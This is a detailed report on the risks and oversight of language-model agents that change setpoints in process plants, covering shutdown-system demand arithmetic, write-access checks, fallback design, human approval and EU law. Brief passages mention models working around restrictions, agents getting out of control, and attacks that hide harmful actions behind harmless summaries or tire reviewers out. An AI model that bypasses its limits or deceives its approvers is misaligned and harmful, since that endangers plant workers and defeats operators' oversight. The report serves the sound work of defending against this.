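Utilities are another shared dependency. Some protections only have to cut power or close a valve, but others have to keep something running, such as emergency cooling, and HSE warns that these depend heavily on water, air and electricity. If an operator asks an agent to save energy, the agent might run the cooling-water system at the bottom of its allowed pressure range. The reactor would then overheat more easily, and its emergency cooling would draw on the same low-pressure supply.

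An operator's response to an alarm can also depend on the agent. When a plant counts that response as protection, HSE typically assumes that it fails one time in ten. That figure is too optimistic if the agent caused the upset and the operator then asks the same agent what the alarm means.

### How an agent could triple the risk

Engineers measure a safety function's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the process needs it. IEC 61511 groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers functions that fail between once in 10 calls and once in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. For a function that the process rarely needs:

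accidents per year = calls per year × probability of failure on demand

In a hypothetical plant, existing faults require a shutdown once a decade on average. The shutdown system fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The plant then adds an agent that makes 200 changes a year, and one change in 1,000 is bad enough to require a shutdown.

| Source of calls | Calls per year | Accidents per year |
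|---|---|---|
| Existing faults | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| Agent | 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.003 |

The risk triples, from one accident in 1,000 years to one in about 333, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. HSE requires that failures of an ordinary control system not place demands on the protection system more often than it was designed for.

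The starting figure of 0.1 is realistic, because HSE does not let a plant claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, which is about 0.09 a year. The agent's rate of one bad change in 1,000 is a guess, and a plant would struggle to measure it. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the plant would need 3,000 changes without a bad one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, which would take 15 years at 200 changes a year. Joo and Kim's live trials included only 36 accepted commands.

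Watching for more frequent shutdowns doesn't help much either, because at 0.3 calls a year on the shutdown system, there is a 41% chance of no calls in three years.

The calculation may overstate the risk the agent adds, because some of its changes replace ones that operators would have made, sometimes wrongly, and because it may catch faults early enough to prevent a shutdown. But existing faults cause only 0.1 calls a year, so the agent can prevent no more than that. Even if it prevented all of them, it would make the plant safer only if fewer than one in 2,000 of its changes were bad.

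More frequent testing could offset the increase. A shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test, so the probability of failure depends on the time between tests:

probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

With one hidden failure every 50 years and a test every year, this gives 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, the figure in the example. HSE's rule of thumb is to test about ten times as often as the process calls on the system. At 0.3 calls a year, that means a test every four months, which cuts the probability to about 0.0033. The accident rate returns to 0.3 × 0.0033 = 0.001 a year. The plant still has three times as many shutdowns, and the tests detect only the faults they are designed for.

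An agent that makes a change every hour is much harder to accommodate. At the same error rate, its 8,760 changes a year cause nearly nine calls. HSE's low-demand category ends at one call a year, and above that rate the simple multiplication is no longer accurate. With a call about every six weeks, a call almost always comes before the annual test can find a hidden failure. The accident rate therefore approaches the rate of hidden failures, 0.02 a year, which is almost 20 times the original risk.

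These figures assume that the shutdown system fails independently of the agent's bad changes. If one in 20 of those changes also disabled the shutdown system, those failures alone would cause 0.2 ÷ 20 = 0.01 accidents a year, ten times the original risk.

### Limits on write access

A plant can also reduce the number of bad changes that reach the process, though many plants may first need to find out whether their AI can make changes at all. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Among operational AI deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure, so the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

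That is more write access than suppliers' announcements suggest, but the survey covered AI of all kinds, including controllers that do not use language. The uncertainty arises because one company supplies the AI platform, another the cloud and a third the control equipment, and none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

In his SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends putting checks between the AI and the controller. These checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, and flag anything outside the normal range. A person should approve changes that affect safety. Most of this is established practice, since HSE already expects control systems to prevent or verify operator commands that might cause a trip.

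In the hypothetical plant, checks that stopped 90% of the agent's bad changes would cut its calls on the shutdown system from 0.2 to 0.02 a year. Total risk would then be 0.0012 accidents a year (0.12 × 0.01), an increase of 20% instead of 200%.

With a cap of 1 °C per change, an agent can still raise the tank from 80 to 88 °C in eight changes, so the plant also needs a cap on the total change, like the one in Joo and Kim's program. A cap on speed can do harm in an emergency if it prevents a rapid feed cut. Engineers could allow faster moves in the safe direction, but that direction depends on the variable. For example, cutting the feed usually makes a hot reactor safer, but cutting its cooling water does not.

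A fixed range can't catch a value that is wrong only under particular circumstances, such as the lower level setpoint for the leaking drum in the simulated acetone plant. Testing the change on a digital twin first might catch the mistake.

The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the checks. A prompt instruction not to exceed 83 °C does not prevent an agent from doing so, and Anthropic's models worked around stronger restrictions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC (Australia's national cyber security centre) with five partner agencies, recommends constraints that agents cannot override and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

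The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, when the system starts. If the control system checks at every command, a permission to switch loops to automatic during a start-up can expire when the start-up ends, so the agent cannot use it weeks later on a loop that someone has put in manual.

### What counts as a safety decision

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies advised that plants should almost certainly not use language models to make safety decisions. This is the firmest official position, but following it is voluntary.

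The advice from CISA and its partners clearly rules out replacing the logic of a safety instrumented system with a language model. It should also rule out letting an agent decide that a trip's thermometer is faulty and that the crew can bypass the trip. The advice is less clear about ordinary setpoint changes. It does not forbid them, but it recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved. In the risk calculation, however, a series of ordinary changes can triple the accident rate without any of them looking like a safety decision. A plant that applies the advice only to its safety system will miss this risk.

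HSE's older guidance covers part of the gap. It says plants should treat any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and assess its risks accordingly. That would apply to a language-model agent that writes setpoints as well as to a reinforcement-learning controller.

Guidance on agents issued by ASD's ACSC and its partners in May 2026 is stricter in one respect. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. The guidance mainly covers office IT and refers readers to the December 2025 principles for governing AI in operational technology. Still, changing the feed to a working reactor is unlikely to count as low-risk. Read literally, the advice would limit agents in most control rooms to searching records and drafting reports.

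By October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had also listed ten voluntary practices for detecting, handling and recovering from incidents in which agents get out of control, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

### Sending data out and falling back

An agent outside the control network needs plant data, but letting it log in and query the historian creates a standing route into the plant. Anyone who takes over the agent or steals its password can use the same route.

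To avoid this, CISA and its partners prefer that the plant push the data out. For example, a program inside the control network can send selected readings to a storage area between the plant and the business network. When data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfer. Some plants enforce this with a data diode, a device whose hardware can pass signals in only one direction.

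With one-way transfer, the agent cannot change anything. A plant that wants it to change setpoints could still avoid a standing inbound connection. The agent would leave a request in the storage area, such as "TIC-204 to 78 °C", and a program on the plant side would collect it, check the tag, value and rate of change, and pass it to the DCS. The plant would initiate every connection, and only a tag and a number would get through. This arrangement protects the network better than the process, because a harmful request that passed the checks would still reach the DCS.

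The agencies also want any process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise plants to set thresholds for switching back, such as a minimum performance or safety standard for the AI's output. Switching back is fairly simple if the agent only sends setpoints to PID loops, because the loops keep running when the agent stops and the operator can enter setpoints as before.

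Holding the last setpoint is not always safe. Suppose an agent raises a reactor's feed but loses its connection before it can raise the cooling. The control loops will hold the higher feed with the old cooling. A safer design stores a complete set of setpoints known to work together and moves the process to them gradually when the agent stops responding.

If the agent moves valves directly, a PID loop has to take over if the agent fails. The loop should start from the valve's present opening (u₀ in the PID formula), or the valve will jump at the switch. A timer can detect an agent that has stopped responding, but not one that responds on time with wrong output, so the plant also needs a separate check on the agent's output.

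### Attacks on infrastructure

The risk calculation treats failures as chance events. An attacker can cause an upset and disable the shutdown system at the same time, so multiplying the two probabilities can greatly underestimate the risk. The current edition of the safety standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), added a requirement to assess security risks to the shutdown system.

The threat has grown recently. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using AI tools for several stages of an intrusion, with little human involvement. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, the hackers had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The FBI named exposed online services, employee and supplier portals, and cloud systems as possible entry points. The cloud connections that SANS found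 between AI systems and control systems could be another.

Five days earlier, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, some at infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. CISA therefore recommends familiar defences, including segmenting networks and giving each account as little access as possible.

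Neither warning describes an attacker changing conditions inside a process plant, and the breaches that Hindustan Times lists were of government data systems. But an isolated test by the consultancy Booz Allen suggests that an attacker can get into a plant's control network quickly. Townsend reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) that AI models starting from a compromised network perimeter reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

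In October the NSA urged owners of operational technology in defence and national security to adopt "zero trust", which means assuming that an attacker may already be inside the network. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that such a network keeps verifying users, devices and communications even once they are inside. For a plant with an agent, this would mean checking each setpoint request as if an attacker might have sent it.

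How much an attacker gains by taking over an agent depends on what access the plant has given it and where it runs. If the agent reads only copied data, the attacker would learn a lot about the plant but could not move a valve. With write access, the attacker could move anything within the range that the checks allow. If the agent also runs on a workstation that engineers use for the safety system, the attacker may be able to reach the trip settings too.

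## When human approval is a real check

A setpoint request can pass every fixed check and still be wrong, and suppliers commonly rely on the operator to notice. When Emerson announced its Ovation agents in July 2026, it said their design "ensures operators always retain command". A buyer can learn from this who approves a request, but not how often that approval step stops a mistake.

Approval can catch errors only if the operator sees what will change, has time to check it, has information that did not come from the agent, knows enough to judge it, and can refuse without penalty. If operators approve everything as a formality, the agent in effect has the fifth degree of authority, writing alone, even if the plant's documents put it at the fourth. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same point about agents in banking.

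### Objections to the five conditions

To see what will change, the operator needs at least the controller's tag, its present value and the new value. The operator also needs to know the likely effect, for example that the furnace outlet will end up half a degree below its limit. Control-room screens are already crowded, and agents produce a lot of text. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a supervisor has to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the values it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other modules. An operator approving a setpoint change needs very little of this, and one line with the two values and the nearest limit is more useful than three pages of reasoning.

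Giving the operator enough time is harder. The fastest pump failure in the simulated acetone plant left about five minutes for a response, and a three-minute check would take most of that. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A hurried approval is probably better than none for changes that are easy to undo, but a plant should not count a hurried approval as a protection in its hazard study. If the response can't wait for a person, an interlock or a conventional controller should make it.

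The third condition is that the operator has independent information. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". The operator's information can't be completely independent, because the agent and the operator both rely on the plant's sensors, and a faulty thermometer misleads both. But the operator can look at the trend on the DCS, check a second instrument or radio the field operator. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses.

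People are more likely to agree with a machine's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. One remedy it lists is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation. On the crude unit, the operator would write down what is limiting the feed before opening the agent's list. Operators won't do this 40 times a shift, but it is practical for the few changes with the largest consequences.

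An operator who meets the fourth condition and can judge every proposal may still need the agent, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, once the agent has identified the unmet condition that is blocking a start-up, the operator can easily confirm it. Judging a proposal to move eight setpoints on a column, however, takes nearly as much understanding as writing it. Dow's Brian Ashcraft expects AI advisers to help newer staff most, but these are also the people least able to judge the advice. Operators who can judge proposals now may also lose that ability, because skills fade without use.

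Few plants would forbid operators to reject a proposal, but rejecting one can carry informal penalties. If the screen requires a written reason to reject a proposal but only a click to accept it, tired operators will accept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for acceptance as well. An operator who refuses a feed increase may also have to explain the lost production the next morning, while one who approves a bad increase can blame the software. Refusing must also leave the process in a safe state. If an operator approves more feed but then refuses the extra cooling that goes with it, the reactor can be worse off than if neither change had been made.

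### Forty proposals a shift

Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals in each 12-hour shift and 1% of them are wrong. Over a year's 730 shifts, operators receive 29,200 proposals, including 292 wrong ones.

| How operators check | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong proposals approved in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Against independent information | 90% | 292 × 0.10 ≈ 29 |
| By reading only the agent's explanation | 30% | 292 × 0.70 ≈ 204 |

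With these invented percentages, operators using the same approval button let through seven times as many errors when they read only what the agent wrote.

At three minutes each, the independent checks take two hours of the shift. On a quiet night that may be fine, because the checks give the operator a reason to keep watching the process. But proposals are likely to bunch together. If 20 arrive during one bad hour, checking them takes the whole hour and leaves no time to respond to alarms.

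The low error rate makes careful checking hard to sustain. About two shifts in three contain no wrong proposal (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), and an operator who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, in which people get used to confirmation prompts and stop examining them, is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. These companies have a commercial interest in this advice because they sell agents, which are more convenient with fewer interruptions, but the advice agrees with decades of research on automation. Attackers could also exploit the habit, and the same document describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks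 designed to tire reviewers out or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

A plant can find out which row of the table applies to it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A typical approval time of four seconds would be strong evidence that operators aren't really checking the proposals. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the agent's proposals are good.

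The more direct test in that document is to plant materially wrong proposals, with software that blocks them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Ten would be enough to separate the two rows. An operator who catches 90% of errors will find at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time, while one who catches 30% will do so about 1% of the time. The plant should spread the ten over busy and quiet shifts, tell crews that such tests happen, and not punish anyone who misses one. Emerson's announcement includes no approval times, rejection rates or results from planted errors.

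### Approving actions, plans, limits or silence

An operator does not have to approve every change separately. The alternatives suit different events.

| Form of approval | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Slow or rare events, changes that are hard to undo | Frequent small changes |
| A whole plan | Rare jobs with several steps, such as restoring a column after an upset | Conditions that shift while the plan runs |
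| Limits in advance | Routine adjustments and fast events | Situations the limits did not anticipate |
| Veto within a set time | Slow, routine changes that are easy to undo | Alarm floods |

Approving each action gives the operator the most control but takes the most time. It also helps if the operator can edit a proposal. According to the Singapore Consensus document, Amazon's platform for building agents has one mode for simple confirmation and another that returns control to a person, who can change the values. If an agent proposes a feed of 25,000 barrels a day and the operator would accept only 24,800, the operator can then change the number instead of rejecting the proposal.

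An operator who reviews a whole plan can see whether the steps make sense together, which is hard to judge one step at a time. However, the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plant can hold the agent to the approved plan by having the program in front of the DCS accept only the commands in that plan. The approval should also lapse if the plant leaves the conditions the plan assumed. For example, if a pump trips at step five, the agent should need new approval before step six.

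Of these forms, only limits set in advance work for fast events, because people make the decision beforehand. For events as fast as compressor surge, a conventional controller, rather than the agent, should act within those limits. For routine work, an agent might move the 80 °C tank's setpoint between 79 and 81 °C without asking.

This saves time but lets more errors through. Suppose 30 of the 40 proposals fall within such limits and the operator checks the other ten properly, which takes half an hour a shift. If errors are spread evenly, 219 of the year's 292 wrong proposals go through unreviewed, and the operator misses about 7 of the other 73. That makes 226, compared with 204 from reading explanations alone. But 219 of those errors can move a setpoint only within a range that engineers have judged harmless, so the arrangement may still be much safer. Its safety depends on whether the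 engineers judged the range correctly, including for cases where several setpoints reach their limits together.

With a veto, the agent makes a change unless the operator objects before a countdown ends, so silence counts as consent. This is reasonable if the agent plans to lower a tank's temperature by half a degree in ten minutes and the operator has little else to do. During an alarm flood, the operator may be silent only because they are busy, so the countdown should stop and the change should wait for explicit approval.

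*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining forms of oversight according to the stakes. It describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form, but says it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. People who only monitor for exceptions need a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. This separation is difficult in a plant because the right response to a rare fault is also unusual.

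### Explanations as grounds for approval

Ashcraft says operators must switch off software they can't explain. He also told Chemical Processing that AI advisers should give more detail on why they recommend an action, because at present he "can't visualize the relationship". But a language model's explanation may be fluent and still not match the real cause of the problem or the way the model reached its answer.

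*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how such explanations affect people who cannot check the answer themselves. High-school graduates received eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answer. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

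| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 47% |
| An argument for the answer | 66% | 42% |
| The model's full reasoning | 65% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 57% | 53% |

Seeing an argument for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People were best at spotting errors when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 42% and 53% could be due to chance. Operators might also be worse than these participants at noticing errors, because they would expect nearly every proposal to be right.

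Other experiments support this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment from 2025 in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on the incorrect ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations increased reliance and slowed decisions without making them more accurate. None of these participants was running a plant, and an operator with a trend screen can check far more than they could, so the results apply best to an operator who reads the explanation and checks nothing else.

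AspenTech's answer, as in the AVA demonstration, is to tie each recommendation to a simulation run that the user can inspect. This is an improvement because the operator can test the simulation's prediction. If the run predicts that raising the furnace limit by 2 °C will add 400 barrels a day, but the feed rises by only 50, the model or the diagnosis contains an error.

The prediction is only as accurate as the model of the unit. If a heat exchanger has fouled since engineers last updated the model, every ranked option can be traceable and still wrong. For approval to be a real check, the operator also has to look at the model run. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to evidence can reduce over-reliance, although few people inspect the evidence behind them. The approval screen should therefore show the main predicted values and the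 date of the model's last update, rather than leaving them behind a link.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In a control room, an explanation should therefore name something the operator can check. If an agent blames rising column pressure on light feed, it should point to the feed density. If the density is normal, the operator has a good reason to refuse approval and can check the vent valve instead. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

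### The EU rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

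The rule names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when it gives recommendations. This is a modest requirement, because an operator can know about automation bias and still approve proposals without reading them. The rule does not expressly require that overseers have information from outside the system or time to check its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems as asymmetric. The division matters in a plant because the supplier designs the screen but the plant decides how many people are on shift.

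The rule does not yet apply to critical infrastructure. An amendment this year postponed the high-risk requirements there until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, many process plants will fall outside the infrastructure category, which covers safety components used in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) narrow the category to operators that a member state has designated as critical. They include natural-gas treatment but exclude oil refining, the safety components of nuclear power production, and AI that only informs, supports or optimises.

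The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* draws a thin line between support and safety. In its examples, software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. Software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not, partly because it doesn't act by itself and only adds to the operator's options. An advisory agent can therefore fall outside the oversight rule because an operator makes the decision, even though the rule is meant to protect the quality of that decision.

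The July 2026 amendment may narrow this gap. Under the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation or user assistance does not count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. It would be hard to argue that an agent that sets chlorine doses at a waterworks is not a safety component. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May, before the amendment, so the final guidelines may draw the line differently.

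Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act covers a high-risk system already in service on the application date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private power company that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the oversight rule, unless an upgrade, perhaps a new language model, counts as a significant change.

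## How control-room procedures change

The EU's oversight rule will not apply to critical infrastructure until December 2027, but a plant that installs an agent needs rules for using it from the first shift. The plant can take some of these rules from existing law, official guidance and a few other plants' accounts of their own practice, but it can only work out the rest by reasoning about how agents fail.

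In the United States, the main law is the process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, text as of August 2026). It covers processes that hold listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. It therefore applies to refineries and many chemical works, but to a power station or waterworks only if it keeps enough of such a chemical. The rule does not mention AI. Two closely related standards, the international IEC 62682 and the American ISA-18.2, cover alarms. The most relevant official guidance is the voluntary document that CISA and its partners published in December 2025.

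| Procedure | US rule or alarm standards | CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for what | Written procedures; qualified operators in charge of emergency shutdown | Clear procedures and roles for work with AI |
| Read-back | – | – |
| Logging | – | A separate identity for the AI |
| Shift handover | – | – |
| Agent notices | Definitions of alarms and other notifications | A warning about false alarms |
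| Switching the agent off | – | Plant's control over AI features |
| Running without it | Written steps for temporary and emergency operation | Thresholds for reverting to other control |
| Training and drills | Refresher training at least every three years | Checks of AI output against other sensors |
| Changes to the agent | Review before most changes | Testing outside the live plant first |

Where both columns have a dash, the plant has to work out its own rule.

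### Who may ask for what

The US rule requires written instructions for each phase of operation, and CISA recommends clear procedures for operations that involve AI, for interventions and for incidents. Neither says who may put a request to an agent. One reasonable division, which is inference, would be this:

| Request | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| A question about data or procedures | Anyone with access to the control-room systems |
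| A setpoint change within the agent's limits | The console operator in charge of that unit |
| A change to the limits or to the agent's write access | A control engineer, after a formal review |
| A bypass of a trip or interlock | Nobody, through the agent |
| An emergency shutdown | A qualified operator, directly and not through the agent |

The second row matters most where several people can instruct the agent. Aker BP, a Norwegian oil company, plans to run its Yggdrasil field in the North Sea from a control room in Stavanger from 2027, with support staff working beside the operators. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), audited the project and found no criteria for when and how those staff should get involved. If both groups could instruct an agent, a support engineer might ask for more flow just as the operator asked for less. This risk is hypothetical; Aker BP's *Demonstrated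 the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* says that AI agents will start in maintenance and planning, and it mentions none that will control the process.

### Read-back and the log

No law or guidance cited here covers read-back with an agent, so this too is inference from radio practice. The read-back should repeat the tag, the old value, the new value and the nearest limit, as shown on the approval screen. The tag, with the equipment's name beside it, can reveal that the change is for the wrong tank. The old value shows when an operator's understanding of the process is out of date. An operator who expects 80 °C and sees 64 should stop and find out why. The new value exposes an error in the number, and the limit shows how much room remains.

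CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from any person's and from the usual machine accounts. If the agent writes under the operator's login, the DCS will record that the operator changed the setpoint, and an investigator will have trouble telling whether the operator or the agent decided on the change. This matters in practice because the US rule requires plants to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release.

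CISA also wants timestamps, inputs and outputs in the log. It would make sense to record who approved the change as well, along with the versions of the language model, its standing instructions and the documents it read. Without those versions, an investigator who repeats the operator's question a month later may be using a different model.

### A setpoint change from request to field check

This invented procedure uses the same two feed tanks with similar tags, TIC-204 on Unit 1 and TIC-214 on Unit 2. The crew wants the Unit 1 tank at 77 °C instead of 80 °C for the next product. The agent may propose values between 75 and 85 °C, and the operator must approve each change.

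1. The console operator for Unit 1 types, "Lower the Unit 1 feed tank to 77 °C for the next product." The system checks that this operator is in charge of Unit 1.
2. The agent looks up the tag and drafts a command, which it cannot send to the controller itself.
3. A checking program takes the details from the command and the DCS and displays one line: "TIC-204, Unit 1 feed tank, now 80.0, new 77.0, limits 75 to 85, loop in automatic."
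4. The operator compares that line with the DCS screen and a second thermometer, then asks the field operator by radio whether anyone is working on the tank.
5. The console operator reads out, "Unit 1 feed tank, TIC-204, eighty down to seventy-seven." The field operator repeats it, and the console operator approves the command. The approval lapses after two minutes, or at once if someone changes the setpoint or puts the loop in manual.
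6. The program writes 77.0 to the controller and reads the value back. It logs the change under the agent's identity and names the operator as approver.
7. The console operator watches the Unit 1 trend. If the steam valve has not begun to close within five minutes, the operator opens the controller's own screen and finds out which setpoint changed.
8. When the screen shows 77 °C, the field operator reads the dial thermometer on the tank and reports the number. If the two agree within 1 °C, the console operator closes the task. If not, the crew treats the difference as an instrument fault and calls a technician.

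If the agent picks TIC-214 by mistake, the line in step 3 will name the Unit 2 tank, but a tired operator may miss the error. Reading the line aloud gives the field operator a chance to object. If both miss it, the flat Unit 1 trend in step 7 will reveal the mistake and limit the harm, but by then the wrong tank will have been cooling for five minutes.

Talking over the radio and reading the dial thermometer are the only steps that bring in information from outside the control system. They are also the steps a busy crew will most want to skip.

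### Tasks that outlast the shift

Some agent tasks can stay open for hours, such as the conditional feed cut in Honeywell's 2025 demonstration. An operator might approve such a cut at 14:10, and the feed might drop at 02:00, when a different operator is on duty and doesn't know about the request.

Under a cautious rule, which is also an inference, every open task would expire shortly after the handover unless the incoming operator renewed it. The handover sheet might read: "If the column pressure passes 4.2 bar, cut the feed from 24,800 to 24,000 barrels a day. Approved 14:10 by the day operator. Expires 18:30." An ordinary program should compile the sheet from the control system's list of active permissions, because an agent that writes its own summary may leave something out.

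The agent should also start a new conversation with each crew, and the outgoing operator would have to pass on any useful history.

Yggdrasil may change the handover in another way. Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy, which supplies the field's control systems, writes in POWER that the two companies are developing systems that produce, among other things, digital shift plans that account for equipment status, safety constraints and maintenance. These plans would list the crew's work, but a crew that shared the plant with an agent would still need the other list, of actions the agent may take without further approval.

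### Alarms, alerts, prompts and notices

A plant that uses agents has to decide which of their messages should sound like alarms. Under IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2, an alarm notifies the operator of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", according to *When is an alarm not an alarm* by exida, a safety consultancy. Exida sets out three other categories. An alert reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm. A prompt, such as a request for authorisation, needs a timely response but is part of normal operation. A notice needs no timely response.

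These definitions were not written for language-model agents, but they sort most of an agent's messages without much trouble:

| Agent's message | Category |
|---|---|
| "Approve TIC-204 from 80 to 77 °C?" | Prompt |
| "TIC-204 has reached 77 °C" | Notice |
| "The feed pump's bearing is wearing; inspect it this week" | Alert, sent to maintenance |
| "The tank will pass its low limit in ten minutes" | Alert or alarm |
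| "Plant data has stopped arriving; take over the feed" | Alarm |

Predictions are hard to classify as alarms or alerts. According to a technical report on GlobalSpec, notifications from predictive models are often alerts, because they lack immediate urgency or because the system cannot handle them as alarms. But BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports an average warning of 12 minutes at Port Arthur, and some responses could need most of that time.

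The prediction can be an alert if the ordinary low-temperature alarm would still leave enough time to act. If that alarm would come too late, the plant depends on the prediction, which then serves as an alarm and needs a priority, a defined response and an allowable response time. IEC 62682 defines allowable response time as the longest the operator can take to act and still avoid the consequence, according to the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange. A language model whose wording and judgement vary would be a poor source for such an alarm, and a fixed forecasting program would be better.

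Exida says alarm systems get out of control partly because plants use the alarm list for everything an operator needs to know. Prompts and notices therefore belong on a separate list, and ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) offers recommendations for them. But a separate list doesn't give operators more time to respond. The usual benchmark of one alarm every ten minutes amounts to 72 in a 12-hour shift. Adding 40 approval prompts would bring the total to 112 interruptions, or about one every six and a half minutes. The alarm rate would still meet the benchmark because the prompts aren't counted as alarms.

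In Control Global's *AspenTech recommits to innovation and service*, W. E. Sanderson of the drug manufacturer Takeda says that the company's anomaly-detection agents for autoclaves (steam sterilisers) send alerts with a short checklist. In one case, an agent flagged an autoclave that had completed a compliant cycle. Staff followed the checklist, inspected the vacuum pump and its cooling water, and found that an external water pump was malfunctioning. Sanderson says repeating a cycle costs €80,000 to €90,000. These agents learn from sensor data and do not converse, but a conversational agent could make its alerts more useful in the same way, by listing places to look before offering a conclusion.

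### Switching the agent off and running without it

Brian Ashcraft's rule about turning off unexplained software doesn't specify where the switch should be. Typing "stop" into the chat only sends another request to the software that may be misbehaving. A switch on the DCS that removes the agent's write access and cancels its open tasks would be safer. A middle position on the switch could let the agent keep answering questions. Operators should not need permission to use the switch, though turning the agent back on could require a supervisor.

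CISA advises plants to specify with their suppliers when AI features can be on or off, and to keep that control for themselves. It also advises them to list every AI component and whatever depends on it. This list would show in advance what else stops when an operator turns the agent off.

CISA gives no numbers for the thresholds at which a plant should go back to control without AI. For the agent on the feed tank, a plant might choose these:

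- If the newest reading is more than two minutes old, the agent cannot write.
- If the checking program rejects three commands in an hour, the agent can only advise.
- If the agent reports a reading that the historian does not contain, the crew stops using its advice until an engineer has looked into it.
- If the supplier changes the model without notice, the agent stays off until the plant has retested it.

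The plant needs instructions for the new ways the system can fail. CISA wants plants to include these failure states, and how to bypass or replace the AI, in their safety and incident-response procedures. If an agent stopped halfway through an eight-step plan, for example, the procedure would have to specify how the operator should find the last completed step, and whether to finish the plan by hand or reverse it.

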